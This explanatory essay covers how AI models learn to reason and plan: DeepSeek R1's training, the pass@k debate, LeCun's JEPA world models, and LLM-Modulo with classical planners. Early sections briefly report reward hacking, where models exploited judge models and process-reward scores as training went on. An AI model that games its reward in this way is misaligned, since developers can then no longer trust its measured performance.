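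The method needs answers that a program can check. DeepSeek used mathematics with definite answers, programming, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles (including the Game of 24), but left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. For conversation and writing, it had to use trained models as judges, and it did so only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because with longer training the model began to exploit the judges' weaknesses. So this approach replaces the outside search, but it still depends on something like the exact rule that decides who wins a game of Go.

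### DeepSeek's attempts at tree search

Guo and colleagues had also tried AlphaZero's approach. They had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, used a pre-trained value model to guide Monte Carlo tree search over those steps, and trained both models on the answers the search found. Then they repeated the cycle.

They ran into two problems. First, the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess positions, so they limited how far the search could extend each node, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guided every step of the search but was hard to train to judge small steps, which made it difficult to reproduce the cycle of improvement that had worked for AlphaGo.

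Guo and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that long chains of thought are hard to evaluate partway through because a model that can revise its work may later contradict what it has just written. A Go position contains nearly everything that determines who will win, whereas an unfinished chain of thought that contains an error may fail, or the model may correct the error two lines later.

They also tried training with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scores. The process reward model was good at ranking finished answers, but in their experiments this did not justify the extra computation during training.

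Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in the same month as R1, also achieved strong results without Monte Carlo tree search, a value function or a process reward model. The success of two laboratories without these methods is good evidence that tree search isn't necessary for training a strong reasoning model on checkable problems, but it doesn't show that tree search cannot work. Guo and colleagues say that their own failures with these methods do not rule them out. They could not get the training loop to work, but they say that tree search can improve a model's answers when it has a good pre-trained value model.

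The finished models also scored higher when an outside program chose among many of their answers. Taking the most common answer raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and in 90% of the problems at least one of 64 attempts was correct. OpenAI reported a similar pattern for o1, which scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. The attempts are independent of each other, so none of these methods is a tree search. But they show that one long chain of thought had not found everything the model could find, so an outside program could still help.

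### Sutton's argument from history

People who prefer training to hand-built search often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton observes that AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that can use ever more computation.

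For language models, the argument counts against a search in which the designer decides what a step is, how many ideas to try at each node, and how to word the prompt that asks for an evaluation. These choices reflect human ideas about how thinking works. With reinforcement learning on final answers, the model makes these choices itself and can improve them as computation grows.

But Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and AlphaZero uses both. He argues against hand-crafted knowledge and gives no reason to think that learning should replace search. Supporters of the AlphaZero proposal can cite his essay just as well, provided their search is general enough. Only experiments can settle whether a model learns to search better inside its own text than a simple, general program can from outside.

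### The objection that training only sharpens the model

To take models beyond their human data, as Legg hoped search would, reasoning training has to produce abilities the base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training mostly does not produce such abilities.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is a rough estimate of how many problems the model can solve at all. An invented example with two problems shows how the measures can diverge.

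| | Problem A, success per attempt | Problem B, success per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more accurate, but it no longer solves problem B, which the base model would very probably solve at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also tested programming and visual problems. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In a separate training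 run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a model might hit on the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly, and 24 of those had at least one chain with valid reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a random program almost never passes every test. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

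They also checked whether the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers, and found that it would. This evidence is weaker because it came from only two problems. Training a small model to imitate R1's written reasoning, by contrast, did extend what the model could solve, and it beat its base model at every k. But R1 had learned partly from its own samples, so this result leaves open where R1's abilities came from.

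Pass@k can also overstate how useful the base model is, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user still has to find the correct one. For problems without an exact checker, a model that is usually right is far more useful than one that is right once in 128 attempts.

### Replies to the objection

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current training methods and left open whether much longer training would change it. Their models were also small compared with R1's 671 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning gave substantial gains only on their larger models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a study called ProRL that trained for longer. The range of solvable problems kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, but levelled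 off on others. The survey attributes many of the apparent contradictions in this research to differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanding capability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because an LLM that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, however small. In practice, what matters is whether the model finds a solution within a feasible number of attempts.

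By that standard, making a model more reliable can be enough to give it new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the chain about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that no realistic search would have solved before. This calculation ignores the model's ability to go back and correct errors, but the effect still means that training can help more on long problems than on short ones.

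*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including problems from a held-out benchmark. A few of these could be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256.

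A second experiment in the same paper is harder to explain that way. Each training run used only problems that the model solved at a particular rate. Training on problems with no correct answer in eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems the model solved more often could lower it, and the declines were larger at higher success rates. On this account, the losses that Yue and colleagues found come from training too much on problems the model can already solve. In plain group-relative training, eight wrong answers provide no training signal, so the gains must depend on the model later finding a correct answer or on some addition to the method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum as another remedy.

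Studies of the networks' internals have not resolved the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be true because they concern different things, and neither shows how many more problems a model can solve after training.

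The newer results make it hard to maintain that reasoning training never extends the range of problems a model can solve, but the losses that Yue and colleagues found are still a practical concern, especially for developers who want to add tree search to a reasoning model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Repeated attempts and search help most on these problems, and ordinary training can eliminate the rare correct solutions even while average accuracy goes up. Developers who plan to use search therefore have a reason to protect those solutions during training.

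## The case that planning needs a different kind of world model

Supporters of tree search and reasoning training start from a language model, but Yann LeCun does not. LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). He agrees that an intelligent system must predict the results of its actions and search for a good plan, but he does not believe a language model can make those predictions. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

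### LeCun's design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system of six modules, four of which do most of the planning. An encoder turns the system's observations into a state, a long list of numbers that should keep whatever matters for the task. A predictor predicts the next state from a state and an action. A cost function gives each state a number, where lower is better. Designers fix part of this cost (damage to a robot, for example), and the rest comes from a critic that learns to predict future costs, much as AlphaZero's value function learns to predict who will win. An actor proposes actions.

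The system plans in a loop:

1. Encode the current observation as a state s₀.
2. Propose a short sequence of actions.
3. Use the predictor to work out the states s₁, s₂ and so on that would follow.
4. Add up their costs: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T).
5. Change the actions to make F smaller, and repeat until it stops falling.
6. Carry out only the first action, observe the result and start again.

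Engineers call this model predictive control, and it has a long history in industry. But in LeCun's version, the system learns the model and much of the cost function from data.

The last step makes the method less sensitive to errors in its model. Suppose a robot hand is 20 cm from a cup and can move at most 8 cm at a time. It plans moves of 8, 8 and 4 cm, but the arm is stiff and covers only three-quarters of each distance. If the robot carried out the whole plan without replanning, it would stop 5 cm short. If it replans after every move, it attempts 8 cm three times, covers 18 cm and stops 2 cm from the cup, even though its model is still wrong about the stiffness.

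Because every module is differentiable, the system can use calculus in step 5 to compute how a small change to each action would change the total cost, and then adjust all the actions at once. This suits continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, but for discrete choices, such as which road to take at a fork, LeCun would use other methods, including Monte Carlo tree search. He also suggests training a fast policy to imitate the planner's results, as AlphaZero does. So he objects to the world model in the AlphaZero proposal, not to the search.

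### Why he rejects words and pixels

An LLM expresses its uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. That works for 50,000 tokens, but the number of possible colour images of 256 × 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for each. Cutting images into tokens avoids this problem, but LeCun thinks it works badly for continuous signals such as video. A model that generates a whole scene also uses computation on details that nobody can predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees beside the road.

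LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes both the visible part of a video and the part to be predicted, and a predictor is trained to predict the second encoding from the first. The training error is the distance between the predicted encoding and the real one. The encoder can therefore omit details that are unpredictable, such as the movement of leaves.

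An encoder that gave the same numbers for every video would make prediction perfect but useless, so JEPA training also needs a way to keep the encodings informative. When more than one future is possible, as when a car ahead may turn either way, the model can produce different predictions by changing the value of an extra variable.

LeCun had a second reason to think that larger LLMs would not be enough. In 2022 he wrote that they could reason only in very limited ways and that it was essentially impossible to give one a goal while it was running. Reasoning models have made those claims hard to defend as written. In a 2026 interview covered by 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he put the objection differently, saying that a chain of thought compares pieces of text by which sounds more like a good plan, not actions by which would leave the world in a better state.

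LeCun's point may describe a model trained only to imitate text, but it fits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards less well. DeepSeek rewarded R1 when its program passed the tests, regardless of how the reasoning sounded. His point is stronger for planning a physical task, where there is no automatic check and the model has to rely on what it learned from descriptions.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

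*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of the design on real robots. The team was mostly at Meta and included LeCun. In the first of two training stages, a model with up to a billion parameters learned to predict the encodings of missing patches in more than a million hours of internet video. This taught it how scenes change but not what any particular action does.

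The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Seven numbers described each action as changes in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The clips had no reward or success labels, and some showed failed attempts.

To set the robot a task, the researchers gave it a picture of the finished result. The cost of an action was

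cost = | predicted encoding after the action − encoding of the goal picture |

The program sampled hundreds of possible actions, kept the ones that scored best, sampled again around those, and repeated this ten times. It then carried out the winning action, took a new picture and planned again. The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The baseline was Octo, a model that learned to copy recorded robot actions and did not plan. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

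| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

A second comparison is closer to LeCun's argument. Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of planner on Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. Choosing an action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though V-JEPA 2 examined ten times as many candidates, so each candidate took about 150 times as long with Cosmos. With Cosmos, the robot reached its target position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed the cup or the box. With V-JEPA 2, in the same laboratory, it placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%.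 With either model, it grasped the box in 20% of trials.

With ten trials per task, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap in speed is large and matters for any planner that has to try many options. The experiment supports predicting encodings instead of pixels, but it doesn't compare either method with an LLM.

It also involved very little planning in the ordinary sense. In the comparison with Cosmos, the program looked only one action ahead, and one action could move the hand by at most about 13 cm. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final position. The program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. Dividing a job into such stages is often the hard part of planning. LeCun's paper assigns it to a module called the configurator, which he described as the most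 mysterious part of the design.

Assran and colleagues acknowledge that planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer the direction of the robot's axes from the image.

LeCun proposes using a stack of JEPAs to make long plans. Meta AI illustrates the idea with a cook making crêpes. The top level predicts that the cook will mix the ingredients, pour the batter and flip the crêpe, while lower levels predict the cook's hand movements over much shorter periods. A planner would choose the broad steps first and pass each one to the level below as a subgoal. The first open question LeCun listed about his design in 2022 was whether anyone could train such a hierarchy from video.

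### AMI Labs and the results of 2026

In 2026, AMI Labs announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before it had a product or a research result in its own name. According to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company wants to begin with data-rich industries, such as manufacturing and robotics, and eventually build a "universal world model", though LeCun gave no date for it.

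The most relevant results so far come from research papers he co-wrote. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has only 15 million parameters and learns directly from pixels. 鉅亨網 reports that it succeeded in 96% of trials on control tasks such as Push-T, in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into place, and that it planned up to 50 times faster than existing methods. Push-T is a small, well-defined task, so these results are evidence of efficiency more than of general ability.

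Two papers from May 2026 concern whether a JEPA learns the true structure of its world or just a shortcut. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem about LeJEPA, a version of the architecture. According to the theorem, LeJEPA's encodings recover the world's true variables, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation under certain conditions. Planning with the encodings then gives the same actions as planning with the true variables.

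The conditions are demanding, because the underlying variables must follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the training data must cover the possible states roughly evenly. In a simulation of an arm with two joints, the model explained about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the data covered them evenly. When the data came from a program pursuing a goal, the figure never rose above 50%. This is a problem for a system that is supposed to learn while it works, because useful work rarely covers the possible states evenly. The second paper, a benchmark, found current models brittle.

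In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero made the broader claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*. Even if other researchers confirm this, a better picture does not necessarily produce better plans. Nobody has yet shown a JEPA system that handles anything like the range of tasks that LLMs do.

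In the 2026 interview, LeCun described a system that would keep LLMs as one of three parts. An LLM handles language and does the work itself in fields such as code and mathematics, a separate world model predicts physical consequences, and a third layer holds the goals and safety limits. Results from V-JEPA 2 also point towards a division of labour. When Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to a language model, the pair achieved leading results for their size at answering questions about video. LeCun predicted that the need for a new approach would be obvious to everyone by early 2027, though he did not expect a solution by then.

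### The data argument

LeCun often supports his position with a calculation. 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported a recent version in November, in which he compares the text used to train a large model with what a child sees before age four.

| | Quantity | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for a typical LLM | 20 trillion tokens | 3 bytes each | 60 TB |
| Text, upper figure | 30 trillion tokens | 3 bytes each | 90 TB |
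| A child's vision | 16,000 waking hours | 2 MB a second | 115 TB |

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 TB. His multiplication is right, since 16,000 hours is 57.6 million seconds, which at two megabytes per second comes to about 115 TB. He concludes from this comparison that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because bytes measure how much data arrives, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 GB by this count. A physics textbook with a million characters is about 1 MB, or half a second of sight, and contains the results of centuries of experiments. LeCun could reply that the repetition in what a child sees is useful, since a model learns by finding regularities. But then the argument depends on what is in the data, and the byte total no longer matters much.

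Two other facts count against LeCun's calculation. Children born blind develop ordinary human intelligence, although vision supplies nearly all the bytes in his total. And V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, without coming close to a four-year-old's understanding. The comparison is not exact, because the clips were short and low-resolution and the model couldn't interact with what they showed. But it still suggests that more video won't be enough without a better way of learning from it.

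LeCun also says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that there are around 300 trillion tokens of good public text, according to Xataka, a Spanish technology site. At three bytes each, that would be 900 TB, almost eight times the child's total.

LeCun's better argument is about how few attempts people need. As 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports, he pointed out in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive in hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The teenager does start with more than 15 years of experience, but LeCun would agree, since this is the kind of background knowledge he wants a world model to acquire by watching. In the same talk he accepted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable.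 That leaves a lot of room for the AlphaZero proposal, although full general AI would also have to cope with the physical world.

### Sutton and Silver on learning from consequences

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, rejects LLMs as a foundation for a different reason. He told Patel in September 2025 that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it imitates people who have models of the world without having one itself. He also said that an LLM has no real goal, since predicting the next token changes nothing outside the text. In his view, without a goal no action is better than another, and the system can't learn from experience that it was wrong.

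The first half of this argument separates predicting text from predicting outcomes too sharply. Text includes laboratory reports, repair logs and accounts of what people did and what happened next, and a model that predicts such text well has to predict some real outcomes. Hao and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments used an LLM to predict the results of actions. But Sutton is right that a model in ordinary pre-training never acts and then sees the result, so it can't test whether a pattern in the text reflects cause and effect.

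Reasoning training gives a model a goal, at least for problems with checkable answers. Patel raised this point, using mathematics as his example. Sutton accepted that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions was very different from learning how the physical world behaves, so success in one was little evidence of success in the other.

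David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, developed a similar position with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. The rewards would come from the results of an action instead of a person's opinion of it beforehand. For a cake recipe, for example, the reward could come from someone who ate the cake instead of an expert who only read the recipe. A fitness assistant's reward might be based on a person's heart rate and sleep over many months.

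Silver and Sutton also worry about reasoning that copies human thought. A model trained on the writing of an earlier age would have explained physics in terms of spirits, and one trained later would have used Newton's laws. Both would have needed experiments to get further. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with world models that predict the consequences of actions, including their effect on rewards. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which says it is building a system that will get its knowledge from its own experience.

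The critics disagree with each other about rewards. An earlier essay by Silver and others had argued that reward was enough to produce intelligence. LeCun's 2022 paper replied that a reward is a single number, so a system that learns only from rewards needs an enormous number of trials, which in the physical world are slow and sometimes dangerous. He proposed that a system learn most of what it knows by observation. V-JEPA 2 supports him on that point because it used only 62 hours of robot data, though the robot's skills were modest.

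### The reply that large models are no longer only language models

Hassabis rejects LeCun's "dead end" verdict but agrees with much of his account of what AI lacks. He told Kantrowitz that long-term reasoning and planning still needed work, and that AI was "still way off" human physical skill in robotics. Hassabis expects to add the missing abilities to the present foundation, while LeCun thinks they require a different one. Hassabis saw more to gain from existing architectures and data, and expected general AI in five to ten years.

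The argument about text also applies less to current systems than to older ones. Gemini learns from images, sound and video as well as writing, so it may be able to learn what text leaves out. LeCun's remaining objection is to how such models learn, since he doubts that predicting tokens works well for video. V-JEPA 2 plans faster than Cosmos, which is some evidence for his view, but Cosmos is one model from 2025, and faster ways of generating video would reduce V-JEPA 2's advantage.

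### Training inside a generated world

A model that generates video can also help an agent that doesn't search when it makes a decision. The agent can practise in the worlds the model generates and then act on what it has learned. Money.bg's *Един от създателите на технологията зад ChatGPT е убеден* describes Google DeepMind's Genie 3 as a system that creates photorealistic worlds in which agents can learn by trial and error. That would give a program something like the unlimited practice AlphaZero had in Go. However, the quality of the practice depends on the model, and at its release in August 2025 Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes. An agent might also learn to exploit mistakes in the generated world that don't exist in the real one.

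Dreamer 4 offers a more concrete test. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced its predecessor, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Collecting a diamond requires gathering materials and making a series of tools, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The earlier program learned by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps, which would be impractical for a physical robot.

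*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how Dreamer 4 learned without playing the real game. It trained on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. A single network learned from these recordings to predict what would appear next, which actions the players would take, and the rewards and values. The agent then improved by reinforcement learning on sequences the network produced. In testing, it started each hour-long game with no items in a new, randomly generated world.

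Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of its games, though it was far more reliable at earlier stages, such as making stone tools. An agent can therefore learn a long task inside a learned video model, at least in a game with consistent rules and thousands of hours of relevant recordings. The result doesn't clearly support LeCun's position, because Dreamer 4's model learns to reproduce the video, which he considers wasteful. It doesn't support adding search to an LLM either, because the trained agent acts without a tree search. As with V-JEPA 2's goal pictures, people supplied the overall plan, in this case a fixed sequence of prompts that guided the agent from one item to the next, towards the diamonds.

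## The case for pairing language models with exact planners and programs

LeCun would replace the language model's world model with a different learned one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, would keep the LLM to suggest plans but rely on exact programs, not the LLM, to determine whether they work.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes an LLM as a giant memory that is not always accurate. This memory contains a great deal about how people do things, but the steps of a usable plan must also fit together, so that work on one part of the goal does not undo another. An LLM's plan for a wedding can look fine because nobody tries to follow it exactly.

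A theoretical argument for this pairing is that an LLM takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it cannot be properly working out the answer at that moment. Reasoning models have weakened this argument because they write more tokens for harder problems.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati's alternative, LLM-Modulo, is a loop with five steps.

1. Draft. The LLM reads the problem and writes a complete plan.
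2. Translate. The LLM rewrites the plan in whatever notation the critics need.
3. Test. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct, for example whether every action is possible and the total cost is within budget. Soft critics, which can be LLMs themselves, judge matters of style and preference.
4. Report. A controller collects the complaints and puts them into a new prompt. A complaint can be a bare "try again", a list of every error, or a suggested repair.
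5. Repeat or release. The LLM writes another draft. A plan leaves the loop only when all the hard critics approve it.

For classical planning problems, the hard critic can be an existing program called VAL. It needs a formal model of the task in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the plan in order, checking that each action is legal and then updating the state. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal.

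Blocksworld, the block-stacking exercise on which Hao and colleagues tested RAP, has four actions, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists as pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Suppose that block C stands on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An LLM might deal with the goals in the order in which it reads them:

| Step | Draft plan | Critic's check |
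|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Legal: the hand is empty and nothing is on C |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Legal: the hand is holding C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Legal: nothing is on A any more |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Legal: nothing is on B |
| 5 | Pick up B | Illegal: A is on B |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not checked |

The controller sends the LLM an error message saying that step 5 fails because A is on B. The next draft keeps the first two steps, then stacks B on C before stacking A on B. Every move is now legal and the final state matches the goal, so the critic approves the plan. The first draft failed because finishing one part of the goal blocked the other, the kind of interaction that Kambhampati and colleagues say LLMs handle badly.

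The plan's correctness comes entirely from the critic. Replacing the LLM with a random move generator would make the loop take far longer, but any plan it released would still be valid. If the critic were faulty, the loop could release bad plans even with an excellent LLM. The guarantee also covers only what the formal model describes. If C were too fragile to carry another block and the PDDL file omitted this, VAL would still approve the plan above.

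The LLM determines how often the loop finds a plan at all. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL as the critic, success in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds, while GPT-4 alone solved about a third of such problems. If each draft had an independent one-in-three chance, 15 drafts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The 82% figure suggests that the model kept failing on certain problems even with VAL's feedback. In a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, the loop succeeded only about 10% of the time, because the LLM rarely wrote a plausible draft.

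Unlike AlphaZero's search, LLM-Modulo tests whole plans, keeps no tree and needs no value function. Kambhampati and colleagues are sceptical of trees built from an LLM's own judgements. They argue that the tree in *Tree of Thoughts* is essentially a way to vary the prompts, and that any guarantee of correctness must come from an outside check, which is easy to write for the Game of 24.

### From PlanBench to o1

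Kambhampati's group built PlanBench in 2022 to measure how well LLMs plan without help. Its most-used set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In early tests across several planning domains, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal.

The group also wrote Mystery Blocksworld, a version that changes the names, such as "pick up" to "attack", but keeps the rules and solutions the same. A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it never uses the meaning of a name. A system that reasons from the stated rules should do only slightly worse on the renamed version, while one that recalls similar plans from its training text should do much worse.

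By September 2024, the best ordinary LLM solved 62.6% of the standard problems, but none reached 5% on the renamed ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati then tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, within a week of its release (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024).

| Blocksworld problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| 3–5 blocks, ordinary names | 97.8% |
| 3–5 blocks, misleading names | 52.8% |
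| 3–5 blocks, random strings as names | 37.3% |
| 6–20 blocks, ordinary names | 23.6% |

The reasoning model o1-preview did far better than its predecessors, but its performance still depended on familiar names and short plans. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds or more and cost about 42 cents per problem.

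### Frontier models against classical planners

Those results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared newer models with strong classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. Each LLM had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. They included LAMA, the usual baseline in this research, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a main track of the 2023 planning competition. A later revision of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

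| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while the best classical planner solved 31. But Gemini solved only 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 34 for LAMA. The LLMs also used far more computation than the planners. The test accepted any valid plan, which suits LLMs because they cannot guarantee the shortest one.

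In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks that required digging blocks out of many towers and building a new tower from them. The planner LAMA had difficulty at about 25 target blocks, while Gemini found the shortest possible plans for some tasks with more than 100.

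These tasks need less search than their size suggests. Each tower contains at most one target block, and the bottom block of the new tower stays where it is, so the shortest plan has a simple formula:

moves = 2 × (blocks lying on top of targets) + 2 × (targets − 1)

With three targets and seven blocks in the way, the plan takes 14 + 4 = 18 moves. A short program could write it out by clearing every target and then stacking the targets in order. LAMA is a general planner and does not have this method built in, so it has to search. Gemini could beat LAMA by finding or recalling the method, without being better at search.

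When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each tower, the recipe stopped being optimal. Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but its valid plans were around 25–35% longer than necessary. The paper is inconsistent about the easier tasks. It describes Gemini's successful plans as strictly optimal, yet elsewhere gives a success rate of about 58% with only 21% of instances solved optimally.

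### How much of the criticism survives

The flat claim that LLMs cannot plan no longer holds. Even Kambhampati and his co-authors, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), credit reasoning models with significant gains on planning tasks that older LLMs could not do.

The effect of renaming has shrunk but not disappeared. With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's smaller drop is hard to interpret because its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure. It identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld. Across the four it never identified, it still solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names, so simple recall is unlikely to explain most of its success.

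Older models remain sensitive to the names used in a planning problem. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Success for Qwen 2.5-72B, a model without reasoning training, fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or illegal. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only 40 problems.

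La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, compared LLMs working alone with a system in which the LLM writes the PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-5.4 scored 33% alone and 100% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% either way. GPT-5.4's result may be a poor measure of its planning ability, since it also scored 5% on a trip-planning test where Gemini scored 98%. Another LLM graded the plans, and differences in settings or grading could have contributed to the gap between the models.

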